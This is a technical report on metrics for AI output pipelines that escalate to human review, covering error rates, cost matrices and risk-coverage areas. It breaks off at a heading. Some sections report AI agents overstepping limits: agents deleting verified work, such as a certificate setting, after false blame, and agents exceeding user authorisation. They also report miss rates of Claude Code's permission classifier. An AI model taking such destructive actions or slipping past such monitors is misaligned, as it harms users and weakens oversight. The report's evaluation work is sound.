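# Evaluation metrics for escalation to human review in automated AI output pipelines

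## What does an escalation pipeline decide?

In an escalation pipeline, software checks each output of an AI system, sends some to a person for review and releases the rest. Companies use these pipelines for content moderation, for figures extracted from financial documents, and for answers to questions about annual reports. They review only some outputs because reviewing all of them takes a person's time on every task, and reviewing none would release some work they would never accept from their own staff. The component that decides which outputs to escalate, called the router, can release bad outputs or hold up good ones, and evaluating it is mostly a matter of counting those errors properly.

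*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes a common layout. A generator, here a large language model (LLM), proposes an answer. A verifier gives the answer a score between 0 and 1 and provides feedback. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the pipeline releases the answer. If not, the generator can use the feedback to try again, up to a fixed number of rounds. If no attempt passes, the task goes to a human expert.

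Suppose an analyst asks such a system for a company's operating margin in 2025. The generator finds the right annual report but takes the figure from the 2024 column, and writes a fluent answer with the wrong percentage. No component crashes, and the verifier scores the answer 0.91, above the threshold of 0.85, so the analyst gets the wrong number. Cho and Sun use the same kind of error, a wrong reporting year, to illustrate that passing verification is different from meeting the organisation's standard.

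More attempts don't reliably fix this either. Cho and Sun prove that allowing extra rounds never lowers the share of tasks released automatically, but the error rate among the released answers can rise or fall. An extra round can produce a correct answer or a wrong one that scores well.

### The four routes

Cho and Sun's workflow has two exits, release and human expert. The router in this report has four: pass, warn, revise and human review.

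A passed output reaches the recipient unchanged, without anyone at the organisation reading it first. A warned output does too, but it carries a notice that leaves the checking to the recipient, who may not read the notice or have the annual report to hand. An output on the revise route goes back to the generator with the reasons it fell short, and the recipient waits for a different text. Human review holds the output until a person has dealt with it, and the recipient gets whatever that person releases, which may be nothing.

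A warning does not correct an output, so a wrong margin shown under a yellow banner is still wrong. Revision produces a new output, which the earlier checks do not cover. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a design for teams of cooperating AI agents, therefore screens each revision again. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, likewise holds that a pass for one version of a piece of software never carries over to the next, however small the change. A pipeline that sends revised outputs straight to the recipient has released them unchecked, even if its dashboard labels them differently.

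Route names are not standard, so two published escalation rates may count different things. In *Jev-LiteMAS*, "escalate" means sending the work to a second LLM, with no person involved. According to Jarmak, the software company Vercel sorts its coding agents' runs into success, flawed, blocked and manual, and ships only the successes.

### How failed checks become a route

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) gives its decision rule in full. AGO tests systems that answer questions from documents they retrieve. It runs on test cases before a version of the system goes live, so it doesn't route live answers, but its rule for a single case has the form a live router needs.

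AGO runs several layers of checks on each case. Some are exact: whether there is an answer at all, whether it draws on the expected source, whether it contains a forbidden phrase. Others look for leaked personal data, passwords or broken formatting. In the last layer an LLM judge scores qualities such as adherence, meaning how well the retrieved documents support the answer. Every check has one of three modes (observe, review or block), and a fixed list of critical checks blocks regardless of mode. The gate then takes the first of these rules that applies:

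1. If there are no check results at all, the case is not evaluable.
2. If a critical check or a check in block mode has failed, block.
3. If any other check has failed, leaving aside those in observe mode, send the case to manual review.
4. Otherwise, promote.

In the operating-margin example, if the answer draws on last year's report when the test case expects this year's, the source check fails, and the gate blocks the answer because that check is on the critical list. If the report is correct but the judge scores adherence at 0.74, below the threshold of 0.8, the case goes to manual review because the adherence check is in review mode. If the judge scores adherence at 0.86 and no other check fails, the gate promotes the answer even though it was taken from the wrong column.

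AGO does not average results. One critical failure outweighs any number of passes, and one blocked case blocks the whole version under test. Consultants review everything the gate does not promote, so "promote" corresponds to pass and the other three verdicts all mean human review, each for a different reason. AGO has no verdict equivalent to warn or revise.

The gate in Maiorano (2026), *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, also evaluates whole software builds, but it decides what to escalate by how badly a check failed. It promotes a build that meets all five targets, rejects one that scores below 70% of any target, and holds narrow misses for engineers to triage. For example, the target for how often answers cite their sources is 80%, so a build that scores under 56% is rejected. AGO, by contrast, sends its worst failures to people, so review statistics from the two would look quite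 different even if the systems under test were identical.

### When a check did not run

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) shows what happens without AGO's first rule. A quality gate in a software release pipeline finished in 48 seconds and reported a pass, although one of its sections had run neither of its two checks and another had run only six of eight. The missing checks needed a database that had not been set up. The gate counted failures only among checks that had produced a result and passed the build if it found none, so checks that had not run could not block a build. Builds passed this way for about two weeks.

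After the repair, the gate compares the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run. It also has a third verdict beside pass and violation, "unable to determine", which stops the release. The next build failed on the same six of eight. This is one engineer's account of one anonymised system, so it doesn't show how common the fault is, but any rule that counts violations will pass an empty set.

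*AGO* is partly exposed to the same problem. Zeloni and colleagues state that absent evidence can never lead to promotion, but their first rule applies only when there are no results at all. If only one check out of ten reported a result, and it passed, the formula as written would promote. AGO relies on a convention further upstream to prevent this: a check that times out must still record a result, and malformed output from the judge counts as a failure and goes to a person. An explicit count of expected results, as in Jeon's repair, would not depend on that convention.

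*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) measures how often a pipeline decides cases it should escalate, using a benchmark of 23,000 credit-compliance cases. In 3,582 of them, the sources needed for a conclusion had not all responded, so the case should have been escalated. A pipeline that ignored missing sources decided 55.1% of those cases anyway. Adding a layer to detect and recover from such errors cut the figure to 6.5%, but the benchmark assumes that layer's success rates, so the improvement is more a calculation from those assumptions than a measured result.

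Not every missing result needs a person. Jarmak would record the verdict as indeterminate, rerun the check and count the attempts, since a pipeline that keeps retrying without a record will collect outputs that passed by luck. Removing a piece of evidence must also never turn a refusal or a review into a permission, a useful requirement from *VeriWeave Govern*, a gate for actions proposed by AI agents (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026). An organisation can test its own router for this by deleting check results one at a time and seeing whether any output changes to a pass.

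### Defect, route and decision

People who work with these pipelines often conflate three things that can be true of the operating-margin answer. First, the answer is defective, meaning that it should not be released unchanged, by a standard set independently of the router. Second, the router passed it. Third, no reviewer made a decision about it, because no reviewer saw it.

If the verifier's score had been 0.70, the router would have sent the answer to a person, but the answer would have been just as defective. The person then makes a separate decision. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows the reviewer to confirm the output, correct it, abstain, or escalate it further. A reviewer in a hurry may confirm the wrong margin, which would then be logged as "escalated, approved". A reviewer may also change a figure that was right.

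The logs record how an output was routed and what the reviewer decided, but not whether the output was defective. Cho and Sun use one symbol for the verifier's score and another for true quality, which the AI system never observes when it decides whether to release an output. They use the expert's judgement to determine true quality, which is reasonable when experts evaluate carefully for that purpose but much less safe for everyday approvals.

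### The vocabulary of errors

Most routers work from a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the output is to be sound. The router escalates outputs that score below a threshold, so raising the threshold sends more outputs to people. Some sources score in the opposite direction. In Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, the score is the probability that an email is spam, and the filter acts on scores above the threshold. Emails scoring 0.99 and 0.51 both go to the spam folder at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first does at 0.95.

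In this report, a defect counts as a "positive", as in Jarmak's monograph. A false negative is a defective output that the router let through, and a false positive is a sound output that it flagged. Some of the literature reverses this convention. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, a false positive is a wrong prediction that the system trusted, which would be a false negative here.

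*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports counts from a release check on 229 retail tasks that AI agents had attempted. The outcome was wrong in 137 of them. The check rejected 83 of these and missed 54 (false negatives). It also rejected 16 of the 92 correct outcomes (false positives).

Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are defective. In that study it was about 60%, far higher than most organisations would tolerate in a deployed system. Suppose the same check caught the same proportion of defects and wrongly rejected the same proportion of sound outputs, but only 5% of 10,000 outputs were defective. It would miss about 200 defects and reject about 1,650 sound outputs. Lower prevalence alone would shift the balance of errors from more than three misses per false alarm to about eight false alarms per miss.

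Scores are calibrated if they match how often outputs are sound, so that of the outputs scored 90% likely to be sound, 90% are. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that always reports 0.7 and is correct 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a router couldn't use its scores because any threshold would release either every output or none. A router needs scores that separate good outputs from bad ones, and they must also be calibrated if anyone is to read them as probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families and found no calibration figures, so an organisation that wants to rely on a model's confidence will probably have to measure the calibration itself.

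### A running example

Suppose 10,000 outputs go through a four-route router and 500 of them are defective, a prevalence of 5%. The numbers are invented.

| Route | Outputs | Defective | Sound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass | 8,000 | 80 | 7,920 |
| Warn | 500 | 40 | 460 |
| Revise | 500 | 130 | 370 |
| Human review | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |

The "defective" column counts outputs that were defective when they reached the router. The 130 in the revise row were defective before revision, and how many still are afterwards has to be measured separately. Similarly, the 250 in the last row reached a human reviewer, who may not have caught them all. An output whose checks never completed would also belong in the human review row.

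The obvious metric for this router is accuracy, the share of outputs it handled correctly. If sending an output to human review counts as flagging it and the other three routes count as not flagging it, the router was right about the 250 defective outputs it escalated and the 8,750 sound ones it did not. Its accuracy was therefore 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%.

A router that releases everything instead would be right about all 9,500 sound outputs and wrong about the 500 defective ones, for an accuracy of 95%. That makes it the better router by accuracy, even though it sends every defect to a recipient. Google's teaching material gives a more extreme example, in which positives make up 1% of the data and a model that never predicts a positive is 99% accurate but useless. Accuracy gives a needless review the same weight as a released defect, so when sound outputs outnumber defective ones by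 nineteen to one, the easiest way to get a high score is to send nothing to review.

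## Which error rates describe a router with four outcomes?

Instead of accuracy, one can compute several rates, each over its own group of outputs. The rates for the running example are as follows.

| Rate | Calculation | Value | Use |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Escalation rate | 1,000 of 10,000 outputs | 10% | Staffing the review queue |
| Escalation precision | 250 of 1,000 escalated outputs | 25% | Judging whether reviewers' time is well spent |
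| Escalation recall | 250 of 500 defective outputs | 50% | Judging how many defects reach a person |
| False escalation rate | 750 of 9,500 sound outputs | 7.9% | Forecasting the queue if prevalence changes |
| Selective risk, pass and warn | 120 of 8,500 released outputs | 1.4% | Telling recipients how far to rely on what they get |
| Selective risk, pass only | 80 of 8,000 passed outputs | 1.0% | Deciding whether passed outputs need a notice too |
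| Generalised risk, pass and warn | 120 of 10,000 outputs | 1.2% | Estimating total harm from a given volume of work |

### What reaches a reviewer

If a review takes six minutes, 1,000 escalations take 100 hours, and at 25% precision, 75 of those hours are spent on sound outputs. Those 75 hours are the first thing to examine when the queue gets too long, though they aren't necessarily wasted, since nobody knew beforehand which 750 outputs were sound.

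The 50% recall counts only the defects that the router escalated to human review. Of the other 250, it sent 130 to revision, released 40 with a warning and passed 80 as clean. It therefore flagged 420 of the 500 defects, or 84%, in some way. Catching the remaining 80 would take better checks. The checks did catch the 170 defects on the warn and revise routes, so if a warning or a retry was too weak a response, the fix is to change the rule that turns a failed check into a route.

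Precision and recall depend on each other through prevalence. *Jev-LiteMAS* gives the escalation rate as πr + (1 − π)f, where π is the prevalence of defects, r is the recall and f is the false escalation rate. Here that is 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.079, or 10%, and three quarters of the escalated outputs are sound.

Measurements in the same work show why precision is a poor guide by itself. It compared several automatic judges on AI agents' solutions to maths problems, after errors had been planted in the intermediate steps of some of them. A small language model raised no false alarms on clean work but caught only 61.3% of the corrupted cases. Jev, a model that returns a decision instead of free text, caught 95.3% and raised false alarms on 4% of clean cases. In a stream of 10,000 outputs with 500 defects, the small model would have perfect precision but miss about 193 defects, while Jev would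 have a precision of about 56% and miss 23. Choosing on precision would therefore favour the small model, which is the wrong judge for most purposes. The 5% defect rate in this calculation has to come from outside the experiment, because an experimenter who plants errors also decides how common they are.

### Scoring warnings

Counting warned outputs as released raises the selective risk from 1.0% to 1.4% for the same set of outputs. A team that excludes them can therefore lower its published figure by attaching warnings to its riskiest releases. The safer default is to count them as released, since the recipient gets them, and to report the pass-only figure as well.

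The warn route also needs its own rates. Of the 500 warned outputs, 40 (8%) are defective, which makes a warned output eight times as likely to be defective as a passed one. But recipients see more than eleven warnings on sound outputs for each one on a defect, and some will learn to ignore them. The most important rate is how often recipients catch a warned defect before using the output, which the router's logs don't record. If recipients catch none of the 40 defects, warning has the same effect as passing, whereas if they catch 10, the warnings prevent a quarter of the harm on that route.

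Selective risk can rise even when recipients receive no more defects. If the router sent another 4,000 sound outputs to review, it would release 4,500 outputs with the same 120 defects, and selective risk would nearly double to 2.7%. Generalised risk would stay at 1.2%. Selective risk is useful to a recipient judging one released output, and generalised risk to someone responsible for the whole stream.

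### Scoring revision as a loop

Suppose the generator repairs 100 of the 130 defective outputs on the revise route and damages 10 of the 370 sound ones. The repair rate is 77% and the damage rate is 2.7%. Of the 500 revised outputs, 40 are now defective, or 8%. This is down from 26% before revision but still above the 5% in the router's original input, so revised outputs need screening at least as much as fresh ones.

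If the pipeline released all 500 revisions without another check, it would release 9,000 outputs in total, 160 of them defective, for a selective risk of 1.8%. If it instead screened the revisions again, with the same recall and false escalation rate as the first time, about 20 defective and 36 sound outputs would join the review queue. Releasing the rest would give a selective risk of 1.6%. That figure is probably optimistic, because the generator wrote the revisions in response to the same check that now examines them.

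Repeat passes also make the escalation rate harder to interpret. *Jev-LiteMAS* divides escalations by completed screenings, including repeats. In this example, that gives 1,056 out of 10,500, or 10.1%, although 10.6% of outputs were escalated. The gap is small after one round of repeats but grows with each further round, so a report should give the average number of passes per output and the share of outputs that ran out of attempts.

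Experiments by Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *YOU'RE RIGHT, LET ME FIX IT*, give some reason to doubt that the damage rate is negligible. They built 365 tasks in which an AI agent holds verifiably correct work and then receives a message falsely blaming that work for a later failure. The workspace contains evidence in favour of the work, but the agent can't reach the systems holding the facts that would settle the matter, so it should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

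Mao and colleagues measured harm by replaying a fixed set of later events on the system as the agent left it. In one task, these events were 60 secure connections to a website, which all succeed if the approved certificate setting is still in place and all fail if the agent has removed it. Across 14 models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the share of runs that ended in damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. Some of the damage came from missing the evidence, but GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement certificate existed and still deleted the setting, which took the service off secure connections.

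These figures are not estimates of damage on an ordinary revise route, because the generator in the operating-margin example can reopen the annual report and check, which these tasks rule out. Still, nine of the 14 models had damage rates above 27%, the level above which revision would increase the number of defects in the running example. An organisation could measure its own generator's damage rate by sending it some outputs known to be sound with a false complaint attached.

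Mao and colleagues instructed agents to reverse verified work only on new, checkable evidence. For two of the models, tested in four agent programs, this reduced the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2%. A gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence, or a user confirmed a second time, reduced the share to 11.9%. This suggests that a revise route should return "the figure comes from the 2024 column", with the page, instead of "the figure is wrong".

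### Putting a price on each error

None of these rates distinguishes a wrong operating margin from a misplaced comma. A cost matrix can make that distinction because it assigns a cost to each combination of severity and route. The matrix below uses invented values, with one unit equal to the cost of one human review.

| Output | Pass | Warn | Revise | Human review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound | 0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1 |
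| Minor defect | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Serious defect | 50 | 30 | 11.6 | 1 |

The warn column assumes that recipients catch some of the defects. The revise column uses the rates above. Each attempt adds 0.1, and a serious defect has a 23% chance of surviving revision, which adds 50. Revision also has a 2.7% chance of damaging a sound output, and the matrix treats that damage as serious. The last column assumes that reviewers resolve every case correctly, which overstates their accuracy.

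Two hypothetical routers have the same counts on each route as the running example, so both have an accuracy of 90% and all the rates in the first table. Of the 500 defects, 100 are serious, and the routers differ only in which routes they send those 100 to.

| Route | Router A, serious / minor | Router B, serious / minor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pass | 10 / 70 | 40 / 40 |
| Warn | 5 / 35 | 10 / 30 |
| Revise | 25 / 105 | 25 / 105 |
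| Human review | 60 / 190 | 25 / 225 |

Router A costs about 2,780 units and router B about 4,360. Releasing everything would cost 5,800, so the policy with the highest accuracy, 95%, costs the most of the three. Reviewing everything would cost 10,000.

Under the matrix, the revise route costs about 908 units with either router, and more than half of that comes from the small risk of damaging sound outputs. Sending the same 500 outputs straight to reviewers would cost 500 units. The error rates don't show this difference. It depends entirely on the assumed prices and on reviewers being available, but an organisation would want to know about it before building a revision loop.

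The cost of an error relative to a review varies a lot between uses. In its content-moderation experiments, *LLM Performance Predictors* sets the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an undetected error. An undetected error therefore costs about 1.6 times as much as a review, compared with 50 times for a serious error in the matrix above. The paper also measures cost against a baseline of trusting every output, so catching an error earns a credit for the harm avoided, whereas the matrix above charges for released defects. Either method works, but a team that combines them will count the benefit of review twice.

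In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) describe two policies with similar scores but different errors. They used Jev to screen 970 chatbot prompts, 720 from sets of harmful requests and 250 from a set of safe ones. One policy blocked every prompt that scored at least 0.5 for harmfulness. The other had three routes. It blocked prompts scoring 0.9 or more, let the chatbot answer those below 0.3, and had Jev check the chatbot's answers to the rest before release.

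The single threshold let 17 harmful prompts through to an answer and refused 27 safe ones. The three-route policy let 40 harmful prompts through and refused 10 safe ones. Macro-F1, a common summary score, combines precision and recall for each class, then averages the results across the two classes. It is 0.940 for the single threshold and 0.935 for the three-route policy, close enough to call a tie.

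But three quarters of those prompts were harmful, a higher share than any ordinary chatbot receives. If 500 in 10,000 were harmful and the error rates held, using the single threshold would mean answering about 16 fewer harmful prompts and refusing about 646 more safe ones. The choice then depends on whether answering one harmful prompt is worse than refusing about 40 safe ones, which F1 does not measure.

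The checking stage blocked 13 answers, but one of the authors read them and found that six were safe. A fuller cost matrix would add a penalty for such wrongful blocks to the review column, whether the reviewer is a model or a person.

### Should the escalation rate be as low as possible?

Some sources treat a lower escalation rate as better. *READY or Not* (2026) chooses the cheapest review policy that still meets a reliability target. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, point out that an agent meant to save human work saves none if it always escalates.

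Others want the escalation rate to stay within a band. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that too few escalations mean consequential actions are going ahead unreviewed, while too many exhaust people's attention. Tallam would therefore measure the rate against a target band, based on the organisation's policy and the threats it faces, instead of minimising it. AWS makes a similar point about excessive review in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, that people who have to review every action start to rubber-stamp.

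Numbers for the band are hard to find and even harder to justify. tianpan.co's *The Escalation Protocol* (2026) recommends sending 10–15% of cases to people and calls anything above 15–20% unsustainable, but this looks like a practitioner's rule of thumb. On the same site, Pan (2026), in *Defining Escalation Criteria That Actually Work in Human-AI Teams*, observes that most teams know what share of interactions their AI handles alone, but far fewer know whether that share is right. Nomotic's *Escalation Analytics Panel*, the documentation for a monitoring product, gives a target for results instead of volume, with reviewers changing the automated verdict in 20–40% of escalated cases.

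The running example meets both of these targets. Its escalation rate is 10%, and if reviewers changed the verdict on exactly the defective outputs, they would change 25% of the outputs they review. Yet half of all defects never reach a reviewer. Both figures describe only the review queue, so defects outside it don't affect them.

A recommended band for the escalation rate can also miss a large rise in defects. Suppose prevalence doubled to 10% while the router kept sending the same shares of defective and sound outputs down each route. By the formula from *Jev-LiteMAS*, the escalation rate would rise only from 10% to 12.1%, still well inside the band. Released defects would double from 120 to 240, and selective risk would rise from 1.4% to 2.9%.

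A band is more useful for noticing that the router has changed. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models the same information about how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then asked them whether to act on the prediction or escalate. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family, and two models were so cautious that the estimate was above 100%. If a pipeline lets a model decide when to escalate, replacing the model could suddenly flood or empty the review queue with no change in the quality of the outputs.

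On balance, the minimisers have the better rule, provided they compare only routers that release an acceptable number of defects at an acceptable cost. Among those routers, the one with fewer escalations is better. Without that condition, the rule would favour a router that never escalates. The band is useful as a limit on workload and a prompt to investigate, but I would be wary of any team that reports staying inside it as a measure of quality.

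### Claude Code's permission classifier

Claude Code normally asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and users accept 93% of these requests. In March 2026, Anthropic described auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding.

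Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases where the agent tried to exceed what the user had authorised.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Misses among the 52 cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false positives, about 810 per 10,000 harmless actions, but let more dangerous actions through. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are, which Anthropic doesn't give. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones, and adding the second stage would miss about one more of them while avoiding roughly 800 needless blocks. The 40 remaining false positives would still outnumber the eight correct blocks, which is the effect Jarmak warns of when the flagged event is rare.

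A false block also does little harm here. The classifier gives the agent a reason for each refusal, and the agent usually finds another way, so "block" works much like the revise route. A person gets involved only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The 0.4% is therefore not an escalation rate and isn't comparable with the 10% in the running example.

The 17% miss rate comes from only nine misses in 52 cases. Its 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that works reasonably well in small samples, runs from 9% to 30%. The exact basis of the 6.6% figure is unclear because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52 (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%). With either three or four misses, its interval would overlap the one for 17%.

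The second stage receives only what the first has flagged, so it can add misses but never remove them. The overlap is therefore no reason to attribute the rise to sampling, though the size of the increase on other cases is uncertain. Anthropic found the 52 actions because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

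Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran the first independent test in April 2026 and found a far higher miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). They used 253 actions from tasks that made the user's aim clear but deliberately left the permitted scope or level of risk vague. More than a third were of a kind that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier examined, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

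Ji and colleagues chose tasks for their ambiguity, while Anthropic collected incidents from ordinary work. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between the two results to this difference and see no contradiction, so their figure shouldn't be read as the true value behind Anthropic's 17%. Both kinds of error also rose together, whereas a stricter or looser threshold would normally raise one and lower the other. The likelier explanation is that these cases are much harder to tell apart. Their result does expose a weakness that a test of the classifier alone would miss, which is that a router can't catch errors in anything it never examines.

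Auto mode has changed since then. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that its miss rate on synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research had fallen from 12% to 7% after improvements. It also reported that the classifier caught far more planted dangerous commands than paid human testers did. Anthropic cautions that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. Jarmak recommends a separate table of hits, misses and false alarms for each type of case, which would help keep readers from comparing 17%, 81% and 7% as if they measured the same thing.

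## How can routers be compared across all thresholds?

All the rates so far describe a router at one threshold. Moving the threshold changes them all, so comparing two routers may only show which team chose the more cautious threshold. A risk-coverage curve avoids this by showing the selective risk at every release rate (coverage) that a score can produce. The basic curve includes only two outcomes, release and escalate, not warnings or revisions.

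### Building a curve from ten outputs

Suppose a verifier scores ten outputs, two of which are defective. We build the curve by sorting the outputs from most to least confident, releasing them one at a time in that order, and recording the risk after each release. The output with the wrong operating margin has a score of 0.91 and comes fourth.

| Released so far | Latest score | Latest output | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
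|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.99 | Sound | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | Sound | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.94 | Sound | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.91 | Defective | 25.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.88 | Sound | 20.0% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.84 | Sound | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.79 | Sound | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.73 | Sound | 12.5% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.66 | Defective | 22.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.52 | Sound | 20.0% | 20% |

As coverage increases, selective risk rises with each defective output accepted and falls with each sound one. At full coverage, it equals the share of all outputs that are defective, here 20%, whichever verifier supplied the scores.

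Comparing routers across all thresholds depends only on the order of their scores. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident scores, on one of their models. It changed the scores but not their order, so the model was no better at choosing which answers to release.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks in the table, 0.131, and lower values are better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) explain in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that this average is the selective risk to expect if someone picks the coverage uniformly at random. Releasing 10% of outputs therefore counts as much as releasing 90%. The router in the running example releases 85%, and its owners would probably never consider most of the settings in the average.

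Papers also compute AURC in different ways. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) starts the curve at the first released case and divides by the slightly shorter range, which would give 0.134 for the ten outputs above. Averaging the areas from several test sets can also give a different result from pooling the cases first, so AURCs from different papers may not be comparable.

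### Why a few confident errors dominate AURC

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) argues that AURC gives far too much weight to defects near the top of the ranking. A defect in first place raises the selective risk at every step, especially the early ones, where there are few other outputs to dilute it. A defect in place t out of N adds (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N) / N to the area. With ten outputs, that is 0.293 for first place, 0.110 for fourth and 0.010 for last.

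*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) gives the weight of a defect in large samples as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of outputs that score no higher than the defect. The weight is 0.69 for a defect in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one at the edge of the top 1%, and it has no upper limit.

Traub and colleagues propose averaging the generalised risk instead, which gives the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Each released defect adds the same amount at every step, however few outputs the router has released. Its total weight is G, so a defect at the edge of the top 1% counts about twice as much as one in the middle.

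### AUROC and the formula for AUGRC

AUGRC depends on how many outputs are sound and how well the scores rank sound outputs above defective ones. The usual measure of this ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a router, it is the probability that a randomly chosen sound output scores higher than a randomly chosen defective one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5.

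The ten outputs contain 16 pairs of one sound and one defective output. Three sound outputs score above the first defect and seven above the second, so the verifier ranks ten of the 16 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.625. AUROC does not depend on the prevalence of defects, so it can be the same for a generator that is wrong 40% of the time as for one that is wrong 1% of the time.

If we draw two outputs at random and use the first one's score as the threshold, AUGRC is the probability that the second is a defect that the router would release. Setting the threshold this way amounts to picking a coverage at random. We write acc for the share of all outputs that are sound, which is the generator's accuracy, not the router's.

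- If both outputs are defective, which has probability (1 − acc)², the second outranks the first half the time. This contributes ½(1 − acc)².
- If the first is sound and the second defective, which has probability acc × (1 − acc), the defect outranks the sound output with probability 1 − AUROC.
- If the second is sound, it contributes nothing.

Adding these gives the formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

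At 95% accuracy, a random ranking gives an area of 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.00125, or 0.025. An AUROC of 0.9 gives 0.006. Even a perfect ranking gives 0.00125, because the router releases every defect at full coverage. In a stream of 10,000 outputs, the router would release 250, 60 and about 12 defects respectively, averaged across all thresholds.

The formula also shows that a better generator can make up for a worse verifier. A generator with 97% accuracy and a verifier with an AUROC of 0.8 give an AUGRC of 0.0063, almost the same as the AUGRC for 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.9. But if two verifiers score the same outputs, accuracy is the same for both, and AUGRC adds no information beyond AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of predictions about rare diseases, makes this point and therefore reports AUROC beside its results at a fixed operating point.

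The next table compares the verifier above, now called P, with three others that place the same two defects differently.

| Verifier | Places of the defects | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 4 and 9 | 0.625 | 0.131 | 0.08 |
| Q | 1 and 10 | 0.500 | 0.303 | 0.10 |
| R | 4 and 5 | 0.375 | 0.194 | 0.12 |
| S | 7 and 8 | 0.750 | 0.082 | 0.06 |

(The AUGRC values come from the formula. Averaging the ten generalised risks for P gives 0.09, because ten steps are a coarse approximation to a smooth curve.)

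R sorts outputs worse than chance and Q does exactly as well as chance, yet R has a much better AURC because Q ranks a defect first. A random order has an average AURC of 0.200, so R looks slightly better than chance by that metric. AUGRC puts the four verifiers in the same order as AUROC.

### How much the choice of area matters

Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six. Rankings under each metric were stable across 500 resamples of each test set, so the changes are probably not due to chance.

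On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC. It placed eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC, while the other placed fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC. Its worse AURC came from a handful of very confident errors out of 446, many of them on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC penalised the better method partly for labelling mistakes. The size of the effect could differ for language-model outputs, since these were image classifiers, but AURC weights errors the same way in any ranked list.

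Labelling mistakes are especially damaging in the small samples that most organisations can check. Suppose a team labels 100 outputs and finds five defects. If one of them is ranked first, it alone adds 0.052 to the AURC, slightly more than the total for a random ranking (0.050). One wrong label could therefore make a good verifier look useless. The same error would add 0.010 to the AUGRC, compared with a total of about 0.025 for a random ranking.

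Zhou and colleagues studied how well samples of 8 to 1,024 items estimate the AURC of the whole population. They show that the usual formula is biased in general, but its error shrinks towards zero at a rate of about √(ln n / n), where n is the sample size. Going from 100 to 10,000 labelled outputs would shrink that bound about sevenfold, compared with tenfold for a simple average. They also tested the SELE score, an approximation to AURC that Franc and colleagues proposed for training. It underestimated AURC and did not reliably improve with more data.

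AUGRC is the better summary for comparing scoring methods in general, but it still averages over every coverage, including those nobody would use. Traub and colleagues suggest computing a partial area that leaves out any range of coverage known to be irrelevant, and they accept selective risk at a fixed coverage as the right figure for a particular application.

### Coverage at a target risk

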